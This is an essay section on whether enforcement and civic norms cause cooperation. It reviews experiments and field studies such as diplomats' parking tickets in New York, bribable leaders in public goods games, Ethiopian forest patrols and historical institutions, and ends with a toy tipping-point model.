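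A causal test would have to change norms and nothing else. Researchers could recruit people from a single city, measure what they approve of, and randomly assign them to groups. They could truthfully tell some groups about earlier participants who condemned free riding, and others about participants who tolerated it. A computer could control the other players' contributions so everyone faced the same amount of cooperation. If weak norms cause antisocial punishment, participants who had heard about tolerance should punish contributors more than those who had heard about condemnation. The test would be most informative in cities like Athens or Muscat, where antisocial punishment is common enough for a stronger norm to reduce it.

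*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* comes closest to this design, but it changed how common cooperation was, not how strongly people approved of it. Antisocial punishment increased when most others cooperated, which goes against the norms-first view if cooperation by most others signals a strong norm. But participants may have learned only what others did, without changing their minds about what was right. The same article describes an earlier experiment that came closer to changing the norm itself, by giving the two choices morally loaded names. The reported effect was that participants punished defectors more, not that they punished cooperators any differently.

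Salahshour and colleagues changed the reliability of punishment instead, and this more than doubled spending on antisocial punishment. So the experimental evidence is better for arbitrary enforcement as a cause of antisocial punishment than for weak norms.

Antisocial punishment does vary between societies. Gächter and Herrmann found it again in Russia, and Bone and colleagues found something similar in India. It probably does correlate with civic norms, but trust and the rule of law predict the results of punishment about as well, and researchers have not separated the three. Weak norms may well be one cause among several. The most plausible reason is that people who see nothing wrong with free riding resent those who punish them for it. But nobody has shown that strengthening a group's norms would make its members stop punishing contributors, or that a group with weak norms cannot cooperate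 until its norms are stronger.

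## Do laws and officials depend on civic norms too?

If ordinary people punish the wrong targets, a society can give the job to officials instead, as Herrmann's team suggested. But enforcement may still depend on civic norms, because officials usually grow up in the society they police and often rely on its members to report offences. A good test would put people from many countries under the same law, first without a penalty and then with one, which is almost exactly what New York City did with its parking rules.

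### Diplomats' parking tickets

Until late 2002, immunity let diplomats at the United Nations ignore parking tickets. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used their unpaid tickets to study how officials from 149 countries behave when nobody can punish them. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, these officials built up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets and over $18 million in fines. The most common violation was stopping in a loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business. About 7% of the tickets were for blocking a fire hydrant.

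Diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel measured corruption with a 1998 index from the same World Bank project as the rule of law index, reversed so that higher scores mean more corruption. After adjusting for mission size, a score like Norway's (−2.35) was associated with about 80% fewer violations than a score like Nigeria's (1.01). Differences in national income did not explain this, and parking was about equally scarce for everyone because nearly all the missions were within a mile of the UN. The pattern also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, when diplomats were probably not working.

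In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city did this to vehicles from 30 countries as a warning to others. The table shows unpaid violations per diplomat per year for nine of the 149 countries.

| Country | Corruption index | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
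| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 0.76 | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.35 | 34.2 | 0.52 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Greece | −0.85 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The average country went from about 196 unpaid tickets a year to fewer than four, a fall of 98%. Benin's diplomats had the highest rate after the change, but even theirs had fallen by 87%. Not all of the fall was due to the new penalty, because violations had already declined after the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001. Some diplomats may also have kept parking illegally and paid their fines, but this was not the main reason for the fall. Fisman and Miguel's estimate that includes paid tickets implies that violations per year still fell by about 94%.

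Violations fell by about the same proportion among diplomats from corrupt and less corrupt countries. This fits poorly with the amplifier view, which predicts that a penalty works best on people who already respect the rule. But the estimate is imprecise. For each extra point on the corruption index, the share of violations that remained after the crackdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 40% lower to 70% higher. Corruption in a diplomat's home country still predicted violations after the crackdown. The penalty seems to have made nearly everyone comply without removing the differences between countries.

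A country's corruption score was only weakly related to its parking violations per diplomat, with a raw correlation of 0.18. Kuwait was by far the worst offender despite a fairly good score, while Greek diplomats left no tickets unpaid, although peer punishment failed badly among students in Athens. Turkey and Oman also had no unpaid tickets under immunity, but their diplomats often parked illegally and then paid. The index also reflects how corrupt a country's officials appear to be rather than what they think is right, and some of the worst offenders may have disapproved of blocking a fire hydrant but done it anyway.

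Good habits also weakened without a penalty. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they had been in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel report an average increase of 8.4% per month, but their regression uses the logarithm of time, so the estimate means about 6% more violations each time a diplomat's stay doubled. The difference between countries was also no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with his or her own earlier record. This is therefore modest evidence that norms weaken without enforcement.

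New York's parking enforcement against diplomats is the best field evidence that enforcement can create compliance, but the case was unusually easy. Anyone can see an illegally parked car, so the city did not need diplomats to report their colleagues. The people writing the tickets worked for New York, not for the missions, and losing a diplomatic plate was a serious nuisance. Fisman and Miguel caution that in many poorer countries, a change in the law may not affect enforcement.

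### When officials can take bribes

In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and Pourahmadi (2017) studied enforcers who can take bribes and who, unlike those in New York, belong to the group they police. In their experiment, 274 people in Canada played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. In each round, a computer picked one member at random as leader. Everyone received 10 points and paid a fixed tax, which only the leader could use to punish others. Any tax the leader did not use was lost, so punishing free riders took no extra points from the leader.

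In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader. For each player, the leader could then punish, do nothing or accept the payment. The instructions used neutral language and never called the payment a bribe. Prepaid punishment funds, described earlier, have no official who can make this kind of bargain.

The bargain is tempting because the leader can earn more from bribes than from contributions to the group project. Suppose four other players are each willing to give up 5 points. If they put the points into a project that returns 0.3 points per point to each member, the leader receives 6. If they give the points to the leader, who keeps them all, the leader receives 20. Even if the project returns 0.6 points per point, the leader receives only 12 from it. A leader who cares only about money prefers the bribe whenever the return is below one, as it always is in a public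 goods game.

Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25%, or about 1.4 of the 10 points. Each point of tax spent on punishment took one point from the target in some groups and three in others. Leaders with the stronger punishment had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. In groups where the project's return was low, these leaders raised contributions when bribery was impossible and lowered them when it was possible. A strong official can force people to contribute or to bribe him, and he gains more from the bribe.

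The experiment also tested two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw what the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they also saw every contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader had responded. The table shows the effect on contributions in standard deviations (one is roughly 3.3 points).

| | Low return, weak leader | Low return, strong leader | High return, weak leader | High return, strong leader |
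|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing bribes | −0.21 | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| Adding partial transparency | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Adding full transparency | −0.01 | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.32 |

Full transparency worked best where the return was low and the leader strong, bringing contributions nearly back to the level seen without bribery. With a low return and a weak leader, it had no effect, and partial transparency lowered contributions further. That loss was only about a third of a point out of ten, in a part of the experiment with 71 participants, so "backfire" in the paper's title is based on a fairly small effect. A rule that forced leaders to contribute all their points also failed or did harm in this setting, although the researchers thought the result was hard to interpret.

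In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) explains that openness shows people what others do, which reduces bribery only if they already think it is wrong or can expect punishment for it. Otherwise, they learn that everyone pays bribes and how much to offer. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure whether players thought bribery was wrong.

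It did ask where they had lived. Those who had lived in more corrupt countries were involved in slightly more bribery, while those whose families came from more corrupt countries were involved in less. The paper describes the first group as more willing to accept bribes. But the published figures seem to refer to the background of the player dealing with the leader, after controlling for the leader's own background. If so, leaders accepted more bribes from people who had lived with corruption, probably because those people offered more. That would be evidence about the norms of targets rather than officials.

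Either way, background had a smaller effect than power. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to corruption raised the odds of an accepted bribe by about 20%, while a stronger punishment roughly doubled them. Growing up around little corruption does not protect officials much against bad incentives. Canada is one of the less corrupt countries in the world, and its students and residents still took bribes readily when the rules made bribery profitable.

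### Why laws need witnesses

Even an honest official can punish only the offences he or she learns about. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite a 2014 survey of fraud cases in which tips led to 42.2% of initial detections, management reviews to 16% and the police to only 2.2%. In their model, this dependence on the public can make a law fail.

In the model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful activity, such as evading tax, and is then randomly matched with a business partner. People differ in how much they would like to evade. They also lose something if their partner behaves very differently, since two firms cannot easily hide a deal if one of them wants to declare it. The law sets an upper limit on the activity. The authorities catch some offenders themselves, and others are caught only if a law-abiding partner reports them. A partner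 who is also breaking the law stays quiet, because the investigators would look at both sets of books. Anyone caught pays a fine and has to comply.

The chance of being caught therefore depends on how many other people obey. If the authorities detect a share *e* of offences on their own, and a share *q* of the population obeys the law and reports partners who don't, an offender's chance of being caught is

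*p = e + (1 − e) × q.*

Breaking the law pays if

*(1 − p) × g > p × F,*

where *g* is the gain from the offence and *F* is the fine. (This leaves out the advantage of behaving like one's partner, which the full model includes.) Suppose that *e* is 5%, the gain is 5 and the fine is 10. If 90% of people obey, an offender has about a 90% chance of being caught and expects to lose 8.6. If only 20% obey, the chance is 24%, and the offender expects to gain 1.4. The tipping point is at about 30%. Above it, most people do best to obey, and those who obey keep the risk high for everyone else. Below it, each new offender is one witness fewer, so the next person has even less reason to comply.

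Two societies with the same law, police and fines can therefore have very different amounts of crime. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of tax evasion, which the International Monetary Fund put at 30% of taxes due in Greece in 2011, while the figure for the United Kingdom was 7%. In a shorter account, they attribute this partly to Greeks' unwillingness to report conduct that has become acceptable. The explanation is plausible, but the two countries also differ in their tax offices and economies, and nobody has shown how much of the gap is due to people not reporting evasion.

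In the model, a "norm" is how people expect others to behave, and no one needs to think evasion is wrong. A country where people disapprove of evasion but practise it would have as few witnesses as one where people saw nothing wrong with it. The norms of civic cooperation score measures disapproval, so it could miss this problem completely.

A high enough fine deters evasion even if nobody reports anyone. With the figures above, the fine would have to exceed 95, and the full model has a similar threshold beyond which everybody obeys. The authorities could also detect more offences themselves. If they caught a third of them without help, the fine of 10 would be enough. New York could do this with parking because its staff could find the offences just by walking down the street. So the model is compatible with the creator view if the state has the money to catch people or the will to impose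 very harsh fines. With smaller increases in the fine, fewer people break the law, but those who still do break it by more, because they now expect to do business with the most determined offenders.

A stricter law can lead more people to break it. When the limit is far below what most people do, obeying it becomes more burdensome, so more people break the law and lose the right to report others, which leaves fewer people to report violations. The exception is when a partner's conduct is so harmful that people obey the law just to keep the right to report it.

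The speed of the change also matters, as Acemoglu and Jackson show with a version of the model in which each generation deals with the one before it. Suppose a government introduces a strict limit overnight. Older people, who obeyed the old rules, are exempt from the new one and free to report younger partners. But a report would force the younger partner to behave very differently from the older one, which would leave both worse off, so the older people say nothing. The younger ones expect this and all break the law. In later generations, the people least inclined to break the law begin to obey it and to report others, but lawbreaking never stops completely. If the government lowers the limit in small steps instead, each generation can comply while still behaving much like the last, and everyone ends up obeying the same strict limit.

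Acemoglu and Jackson show that a sudden law can fail where a gradual one succeeds. Their example is smoking, which governments banned first in places like restaurants and cinemas and later in offices. The formal result is narrower than the example suggests, because they prove it for a society where the authorities rarely detect offences by themselves, people care a great deal about fitting in with their partners, and people choose their conduct with only the previous generation in mind. They do not show how common such cases are.

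The model also helps to explain which laws are hardest to enforce. Smugglers mostly deal with other smugglers, so few honest people can report them, whereas a firm that cheats on tax is more likely to have an honest supplier who could report it. One law can also make others harder to enforce. If the police treat a large part of a neighbourhood as criminals because of minor drug offences, those people will not report thefts or gangs. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that legalising some minor offences could help the police with serious ones.

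The model is probably too optimistic about honest witnesses. In the model, they always report an offender when everyone faces the same law, but people who report a colleague or a neighbour may lose their friends or their job. The students in London faced a similar risk and punished less once their targets could strike back. A law against retaliation does not always remove this risk. But the model may be too pessimistic about guilty witnesses, since a government can offer them an amnesty.

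Acemoglu and Jackson also leave out what people learn about each other from a law. They contrast their approach with *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010), in which people behave well partly to show what kind of person they are, and a new law can reveal what society values. A law could then change behavior even if nobody reported violations.

### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

Evidence from real communities about witnesses is harder to find, but some comes from a forest programme in Ethiopia's Bale Mountains. Cattle there had been eating the young trees, and the forest was shrinking by 3% a year. In 2000, the regional government began giving local groups the right to manage their own blocks of forest, where they could take timber and graze their animals. In return, they had to preserve the tree cover. Inspectors periodically count the young trees, and groups with fewer pay higher rent.

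The rent is an outside penalty, like the loss of a diplomatic plate, but the whole group pays it. A herder who lets his cattle into the forest keeps the benefit and shares the extra rent with everyone else, so the group itself has to find and stop him.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) used a laboratory-style game to measure conditional cooperation in 49 of these groups and asked members how much they patrolled the forest. Both measures helped to explain why some groups looked after their forest better than others. The study therefore connects choices in a game with the state of actual forests.

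It left open whether groups with good members also needed good rules. Rustagi examined this in a later paper, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*. He again measured conditional cooperation with a game, played by two anonymous people who met only once. He measured rules by how many months a year a group's written regulations banned grazing. About 46% of the groups had such a ban, which lasted two to five months, and members enforced it themselves.

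The forests had from 13 to more than 165 young trees per hectare, with an average of 67. Groups did best when they had both a ban and many conditional cooperators. An increase of one standard deviation in the combination of the two was associated with 24 more young trees per hectare. Conditional cooperation made no clear difference without a ban, and a ban without conditional cooperators either made no difference or was associated with slightly fewer trees. Rustagi suggests that unenforced rules may frustrate people, or that free riders may punish those who try to enforce them, as some did in the sixteen cities.

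The patrols seem to be the reason. Conditional cooperators in groups with a ban spent twice as much time watching the forest as those in groups without one. They were almost certain that the group would punish anyone who damaged it, and they reported less damage. The ban seems to have worked by giving willing people a definite rule to enforce through their patrols. This supports the view that the rules of enforcement matter, but also shows that the same rule can be useless in another group.

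Nobody assigned the groups their rules or members at random, so something else might explain their success, such as better soil or less need for grazing land. Rustagi tested this by comparing young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, with conifers, which they avoid. If the combination of rules and people works by keeping cattle out, it should help broadleaf trees and make no difference to conifers. He found this pattern, and the effect was largest for *Hagenia abyssinica*, a species that cattle particularly like. Good soil or careful planting would probably have helped conifers as well. The result also held in comparisons between neighbouring groups and in a second tree count seven years after the first.

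However, a group that happened to have fewer cattle would show the same pattern. Rustagi controlled for inequality in livestock ownership and for several features of the land, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. His measure of civic spirit is also narrow, because people can be conditional cooperators without disapproving of free riding.

### Enforcers, witnesses and targets

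The norms of the people facing punishment seem to matter least. Diplomats from countries with very different norms nearly all stopped leaving tickets unpaid once the city could take their licence plates. Their norms still affected how many offences the city had to handle, and that difference might have mattered in a city with fewer staff. But the penalty also worked on people who did not already agree with the rule, contrary to what the amplifier view would suggest.

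Witnesses matter when an offence is hard to see. Every group in the Bale Mountains was under the same regional authority and faced the same kind of rent, yet their forests differed by a factor of more than twelve. An inspector who counts trees every few years cannot tell whose cattle ate the missing ones. Only the neighbours can find that out, and they have to be willing to spend time doing it.

Enforcers from outside the community therefore solve only part of the problem. Acemoglu and Jackson write that many British laws in colonies such as India and Kenya went unenforced because they conflicted with local norms and customs. The officials behind those laws were also outsiders, but they needed local cooperation. Acemoglu and Jackson also credit federal civil rights law with transforming conduct in the American South, where racial discrimination had been common. Perhaps federal officials could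 do more without local help, but the article uses both cases as illustrations and does not test why the outcomes differed.

The conduct of enforcers matters everywhere, because an official who can sell exemptions may do more harm as he gets more power. It is less clear whether that conduct depends on norms. In the bribery experiment, the leaders' choices depended heavily on what the rules let them earn, and in one setting full transparency nearly restored contributions with the same people in place. New York's ticket writers may have been honest, or the system may have given diplomats little to gain by bribing them.

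None of these studies varied the norms of enforcers, witnesses and targets separately. An experiment could do so by recruiting leaders from one city and players from another, and varying whether leaders see offences directly or rely on reports. If leaders from Copenhagen raised contributions in Athens only when they could see every offence, the problem would be witnesses' reports. If leaders from Athens took more bribes than leaders from Copenhagen under identical rules, officials' own norms would matter too.

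## Can enforcement build the norms it needs?

Institutions that enforce cooperation need honest officials and willing witnesses, and they may also help produce them. In a city that has punished free riding for decades, residents may contribute out of habit and disapprove of neighbours who don't. Enforcement could then create, over a generation, the norms it depends on from year to year.

Living under good enforcement might change people in two ways. They might behave better where nobody enforces anything, and they might become better enforcers, who punish free riders and leave contributors alone. Better behavior means fewer offences, but an institution that lacks witnesses needs better enforcers. Evidence that people become more generous is therefore not enough to show that enforcement builds the norms it needs.

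### Habits formed in twenty minutes

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether a short experience of good or bad rules changes how people treat strangers. At a Harvard laboratory, they randomly assigned sessions to one of two versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the favourable version, two partners had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round together. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained 1 unit at once but risked losing 3 units in each later round, of which there were seven on average. In the unfavourable version, the chance of another round was only 1 in 8, and cheating gained 2 units while risking an average later loss of less than half a unit. Players learned to cooperate in the favourable version and to cheat in the unfavourable one.

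After less than 20 minutes of this, 96 participants played single-round games with anonymous partners. One was the dictator game, in which a player divides money with someone who has no say. Players from the favourable version gave away 22.7%, and those from the unfavourable version 9.5%. Players might have been repaying people from the first game, so Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had taken no part in it. Players gave 27.4% after the favourable version and 16.5% after the unfavourable one, a gap nearly as large as before.

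In a further experiment, 122 people played punishment games instead. As uninvolved observers, those from the favourable version spent more on punishing selfish players and aimed their punishment more precisely. In a public goods game, the two groups punished low contributors about equally. Antisocial punishment was almost absent after the favourable version and more common after the unfavourable one, although this difference could be due to chance. The sixteen cities differed in the same way, but the people in this experiment all came from one participant pool. If a larger experiment confirmed the result, it would suggest that antisocial punishment is less a fixed trait of a culture than a habit people learn where cooperation doesn't benefit them.

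This experiment rewarded cooperation only through the prospect of meeting again. *From good institutions to good norms* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) used a punishing authority instead. In that study, 516 Americans played ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. Some groups had no punishment. In the others, a computer inspected each player with a fixed probability between 5% and 20% per round and took 1.5 points for every point an inspected player had kept.

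The threat of inspection was weak because keeping a point gained a player 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version, while even a 20% chance of inspection took away only 0.3 points on average. Yet contributions averaged 83% of the maximum with inspections and 46% without, and a 5% chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20% chance.

Afterwards, players who had faced inspections gave strangers 32.4% of their money in the dictator game, while the others gave 25.3%. But they did not spend significantly more on punishing a selfish stranger (28.4% of their money, compared with 25.6%). Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that people learn the particular behavior that institutions reward. The inspections had made contributing worthwhile but had not rewarded punishment.

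The order of the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the Harvard result. At Harvard, participants always decided how much to give just before they decided how much to punish. Half of the participants in the online experiment also played the dictator game first, and in that half inspections led to more punishment. People who have just kept the money for themselves may feel hypocritical about punishing someone else for doing the same.

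The finding that inspections did not make people punish more is less certain than the finding about generosity. The estimate is consistent with anything from a slight fall in punishment to a rise of about 11 percentage points, which would be a large effect. Other evidence supports the finding, however. In a survey of 707 Americans, Stagnaro and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more to strangers but did not punish selfishness more. They also cite an experiment by Romaniuc and colleagues in which central punishment made people less willing to punish their peers later.

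### Courts and protection rackets

In many places with weak institutions, only those who pay get enforcement. Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean (2014), in *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation*, compared a mafia-style protection racket with an impartial court, using 346 people in Italy and Kosovo. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. They then traded for ten rounds without enforcement and ten rounds under one of the two systems, with a new partner each time, before playing the trust game again.

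Two honest traders earned 20 euros each, but a trader who cheated an honest partner earned 30 and left the partner with nothing. Under the protection system, traders could pay 5 euros in advance to secure their earnings, even when they cheated a partner who had not paid. Under the court system, traders could choose to use the court and paid 2 euros only if their partner cheated. The court then fined every cheat 5 euros, including a cheat who had brought the case. On average, people cheated in 3.65 of the ten rounds under protection and in 2.20 under the courts.

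| | Protection, before | Protection, after | Courts, before | Courts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent, out of 10 euros | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Share returned | 48% | 45% | 58% | 60% |

The final gap in the share returned was about 16 percentage points, but about ten of those were there from the start, because chance had put more trustworthy people in the court sessions in Kosovo. It is fairer to compare people's choices with their own earlier ones. People returned 2 points more after trading under the courts and 4 points less after trading under the protection racket, a statistically significant difference. The gap therefore widened more because of the fall under protection than because of the rise under the courts. The change in how much people sent did not differ significantly between the two groups by the usual standard. The experiment had no group that went on trading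 without enforcement, so it cannot show whether trust would have changed anyway.

Two further results support the view that enforcement creates cooperation. People who were more trusting at the start cheated less, but only when they had no impartial court. Cassar and colleagues found that the courts raised later trust about equally among people who began with high and low trust. If enforcement only amplified existing norms, its effect should have been larger in the high-trust group.

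### Cooperation where nobody checks

Even good enforcement covers only part of what people do. A tax office, for example, can check wages more easily than cash payments. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, studied whether enforcement in one activity changes behavior in another. Groups of four played two public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. The games were identical except that in one, anyone who gave less than a required minimum lost all their earnings from that game for the round.

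In the working-paper version, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) report results for 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich. The rule raised contributions in the game it governed, and raised them 30 to 40% as much in the other game. After the researchers removed the rule, students who had played under it still gave more in a single-round game, both to the same partners and to strangers.

The students also took the standard test of conditional cooperation. Those who had played under the rule promised to contribute more and expected more from others. Their promises did not depend on guesses about what others would do, so the rule seems to have changed their willingness to contribute as well as their expectations. This is some of the best laboratory evidence that enforcement can strengthen conditional cooperation.

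The effect on the other game grew over time when the required minimum rose gradually, but not when it started at the full 20 tokens. The first groups with a rising minimum had chosen it by vote, so the vote might have caused the growth. Engl and colleagues therefore imposed the same rising minimum on other groups without a vote, and the effect grew there too. Gradual change also works better in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, but there the reason is that people stop reporting violations when a law is introduced suddenly. That can't explain this result, because the experiment didn't rely on people reporting violations.

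None of these four experiments followed people beyond a single session of at most about two and a half hours. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two other experiments in which cooperation fell rapidly once the rules stopped supporting it. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that contributions did not return to baseline immediately after incentives ended, but that the effects of rewards persisted much more than those of sanctions. This difference counts somewhat against the idea that punishment builds norms.

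Peysakhovich and Rand reply that people live under real institutions every day, not just for 20 minutes, which renews the habit before it fades. A short-lived change can also have lasting effects if it moves a group from no cooperation to cooperation that sustains itself.

### Evidence from former states

History covers longer periods than experiments do, but nobody assigned societies their institutions at random. Researchers therefore look for cases where historical accident gave similar communities different governments.

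The Habsburg Empire, which collapsed in 1918, had a reputation for well-respected local officials. Its former border now runs through several countries, including Poland, Romania and Ukraine, so people on both sides within each country have shared the same national institutions for about a century. *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, 2016) compared people who live close to this border. Those on the Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to pay them bribes. The comparison shows the empire's influence only if the two sides were otherwise alike. To check this, the researchers repeated it with the border shifted on the map and found no similar differences.

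People on the Habsburg side did not trust others more in general, so the empire seems to have left behind an attitude to officials rather than a broad civic spirit. A simpler explanation, which Cassar and colleagues point out, is that the local courts and police there may still be less corrupt. If so, residents may trust them because they deserve it, and better institutions have survived rather than a norm.

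Devesh Rustagi, who studied the Ethiopian forest groups, used another historical accident in *Historical Self-Governance and Norms of Cooperation* (2024). The Zähringen dynasty, which ruled parts of medieval Switzerland, died out in 1218 because its last duke left no heir. Some municipalities then became self-governing, while others remained under feudal rule for about 600 more years. Residents had no control over whether the duke had an heir, so the difference in government is unlikely to reflect how cooperative they already were. People from the self-governing municipalities are more cooperative today, both in an experiment and in surveys, and referendum records show higher turnout there over the past 150 years.

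The Swiss study provides stronger evidence about norms than the Habsburg one because it measured both citizens' attitudes and their cooperation with each other. But self-government involves more than enforcement. People who govern themselves also make the rules, and they often have to apply them to their neighbours. This gives them practice in applying rules, which participants in the inspection experiment could leave to a computer.

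Evidence from the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, points in the opposite direction. From the early 17th century the kingdom had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, while neighbouring peoples had much simpler governments. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) compared descendants of the kingdom's people with descendants of people from just outside it. In one task, participants divided money according to private die rolls, so the researchers could detect cheating only in the averages. Kuba descendants followed the rules less and cheated more for money.

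The comparison assumes that the two populations were similar before the kingdom arose. Many of their members trace their origins to the same ancestor, which makes this more plausible. Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching honesty when the state already punishes dishonesty, and Kuba parents did consider it less important to teach children to follow rules. But a kingdom also taxes people and raises an army, so its subjects may have learned to resent rules rather than to rely on courts.

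The Swiss and Kuba results may both be right if people's own practice in enforcing norms matters more than how strong the enforcement is. When a state does all the punishing, people don't need to punish anyone themselves, and they may stop teaching their children to do it. Self-governing villagers still have to teach them. This would also fit the laboratory finding that inspections made people more generous but not better enforcers. It is only a guess, because Switzerland and the Congo differ in many other ways and the two studies measured different kinds of behavior.

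A comparison of 23 countries seems at first to contradict the Kuba result. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) asked young people to roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. Reporting one to five paid that number of units and reporting a six paid nothing, so honest reports would average 2.5 units. People who always reported the better of their two rolls would average about 3.5, and those who lied as much as possible would claim 5. Average claims were higher in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, but they did not come close to 5 in any country, so most people seem to have bent the rule rather than ignored it.

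Gächter and Schulz used scores for rule-breaking from 2003, when the participants were too young to have influenced them. The participants' own dishonesty therefore cannot have caused their country's corruption, but their parents' norms could have caused both the corruption and the participants' dishonesty. The results are consistent with institutions shaping norms, though they are weaker evidence of cause than the Swiss accident.

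Italy shows that norms may change slowly even under shared laws. *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?* reports that northern Italians cooperate more than southern Italians and that the two groups respond differently to the same incentives. It concludes that the gap comes at least partly from social norms and that equal incentives would not completely remove it. Both regions have had the same national laws for generations, but enforcement has differed in practice, so Italy is not a clean test of what equally good enforcement could achieve.

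### When a fine becomes a price

Enforcement can also weaken an existing norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups gradually rose to about twice their previous level and stayed high after the centres removed the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

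Fines and other incentives can weaken people's moral motives, an effect economists call crowding out. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments and found that this happens often, and that incentives strengthen moral motives less often. They describe several ways a fine can weaken these motives. It may suggest that the person who set it is selfish or distrustful, or make a moral decision look like a business one. It may also offend people who dislike being controlled, or gradually change what they learn to care about. The effect therefore depends on what the fine means to people as well as on its size.

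The inspection experiment is hard to reconcile with a general version of this claim. If players had treated the fine as a price, they would have paid it, because keeping their points was profitable even at the highest chance of inspection. Instead, contributions nearly doubled, and players were more generous afterwards. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* likewise found that fines too small to make cooperation profitable still increased it significantly. One explanation it offers is that fines draw attention to misbehavior.

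Stagnaro and colleagues thought that harsher inspections than theirs might replace people's own motives. The two-game experiment suggests that harshness alone is not enough to do this. Players who fell one token short of its rule lost all their earnings from that game, yet the rule still raised contributions in the other game.

These experiments are compatible with the day-care result, because their participants were strangers with no existing relationship to spoil, whereas parents and teachers had an informal understanding before the fine. Peysakhovich and Rand also cite a trust experiment by Bohnet and Baytelman (2007), in which communication, punishment and repeated play raised trust almost entirely by changing what people expected of each other. If anything, these measures weakened people's willingness to trust for its own sake. Crowding out therefore seems most likely where people already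 feel a duty and can pay a fine to escape it. It is less of a risk in groups without such a norm.

### An illustration of a tipping point

A small model can show how enforcement may both depend on norms and create them. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real society. Let *x* be the share of people in a community who punish free riders and leave contributors alone. The rest sometimes punish contributors. Suppose each extra token someone contributes avoids 0.3 punishment points if everyone punishes well, and attracts 0.1 more points if nobody does. In a mixed community, each extra token then avoids

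*d = 0.3x − 0.1(1 − x) = 0.4x − 0.1*

points. With the payoffs of the sixteen-city game, contributing pays if *d* is greater than 0.2, which here means that *x* must be above 75%.

Suppose also that people learn from the punishment they see. When it makes contributing pay, some of those who had punished badly start to punish well. When it doesn't, some good punishers give up or turn on contributors. A simple rule for this is

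*next year's x = x + (d − 0.2) = 1.4x − 0.3,*

with *x* never going below 0 or above 100%. If the community has no punishment at all, *x* stays the same, because there is nothing to learn from.

Under this rule, the gap between a community's share of good punishers and 75% grows by 40% every year. A community that starts at 80% has 82% good punishers after one year and 100% after five. One that starts at 70% has 68% after one year and 48% after five. The same right to punish therefore amplifies the initial difference, strengthening the norm in the first community and undermining it in the second.

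Adding a central authority that fines free riders and does not take bribes lowers the tipping point from 75% to 55%, because its fines have the same effect as sparing people another 0.08 punishment points for each token they contribute. The table compares peer punishment alone with peer punishment plus an authority that operates for only the first two years.

| Good punishers at the start | Peers alone, after 2 years | Peers alone, after 5 years | With authority, after 2 years | With authority, after 5 years |
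|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 65% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| 40% | 6% | 0% | 26% | 0% |

In the community that starts at 80%, the authority only speeds up what would have happened anyway. In the one that starts at 40%, it slows the decline but does not stop it. In the one that starts at 70%, it creates a norm that lasts after the authority is gone. Researchers who studied only the 80% and 40% communities would conclude that enforcement amplifies existing norms, while those who studied only the 70% community would conclude that it creates them.

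A stronger authority could rescue the community that starts at 40%, but it would have to stay longer. If its fines were worth 0.2 points per token, the share of good punishers would reach 66% after three years and 83% after four. If it left after three years, the share would fall again, because peers need 75% to manage alone. A short trial of a good institution could therefore fail where a longer one would succeed.

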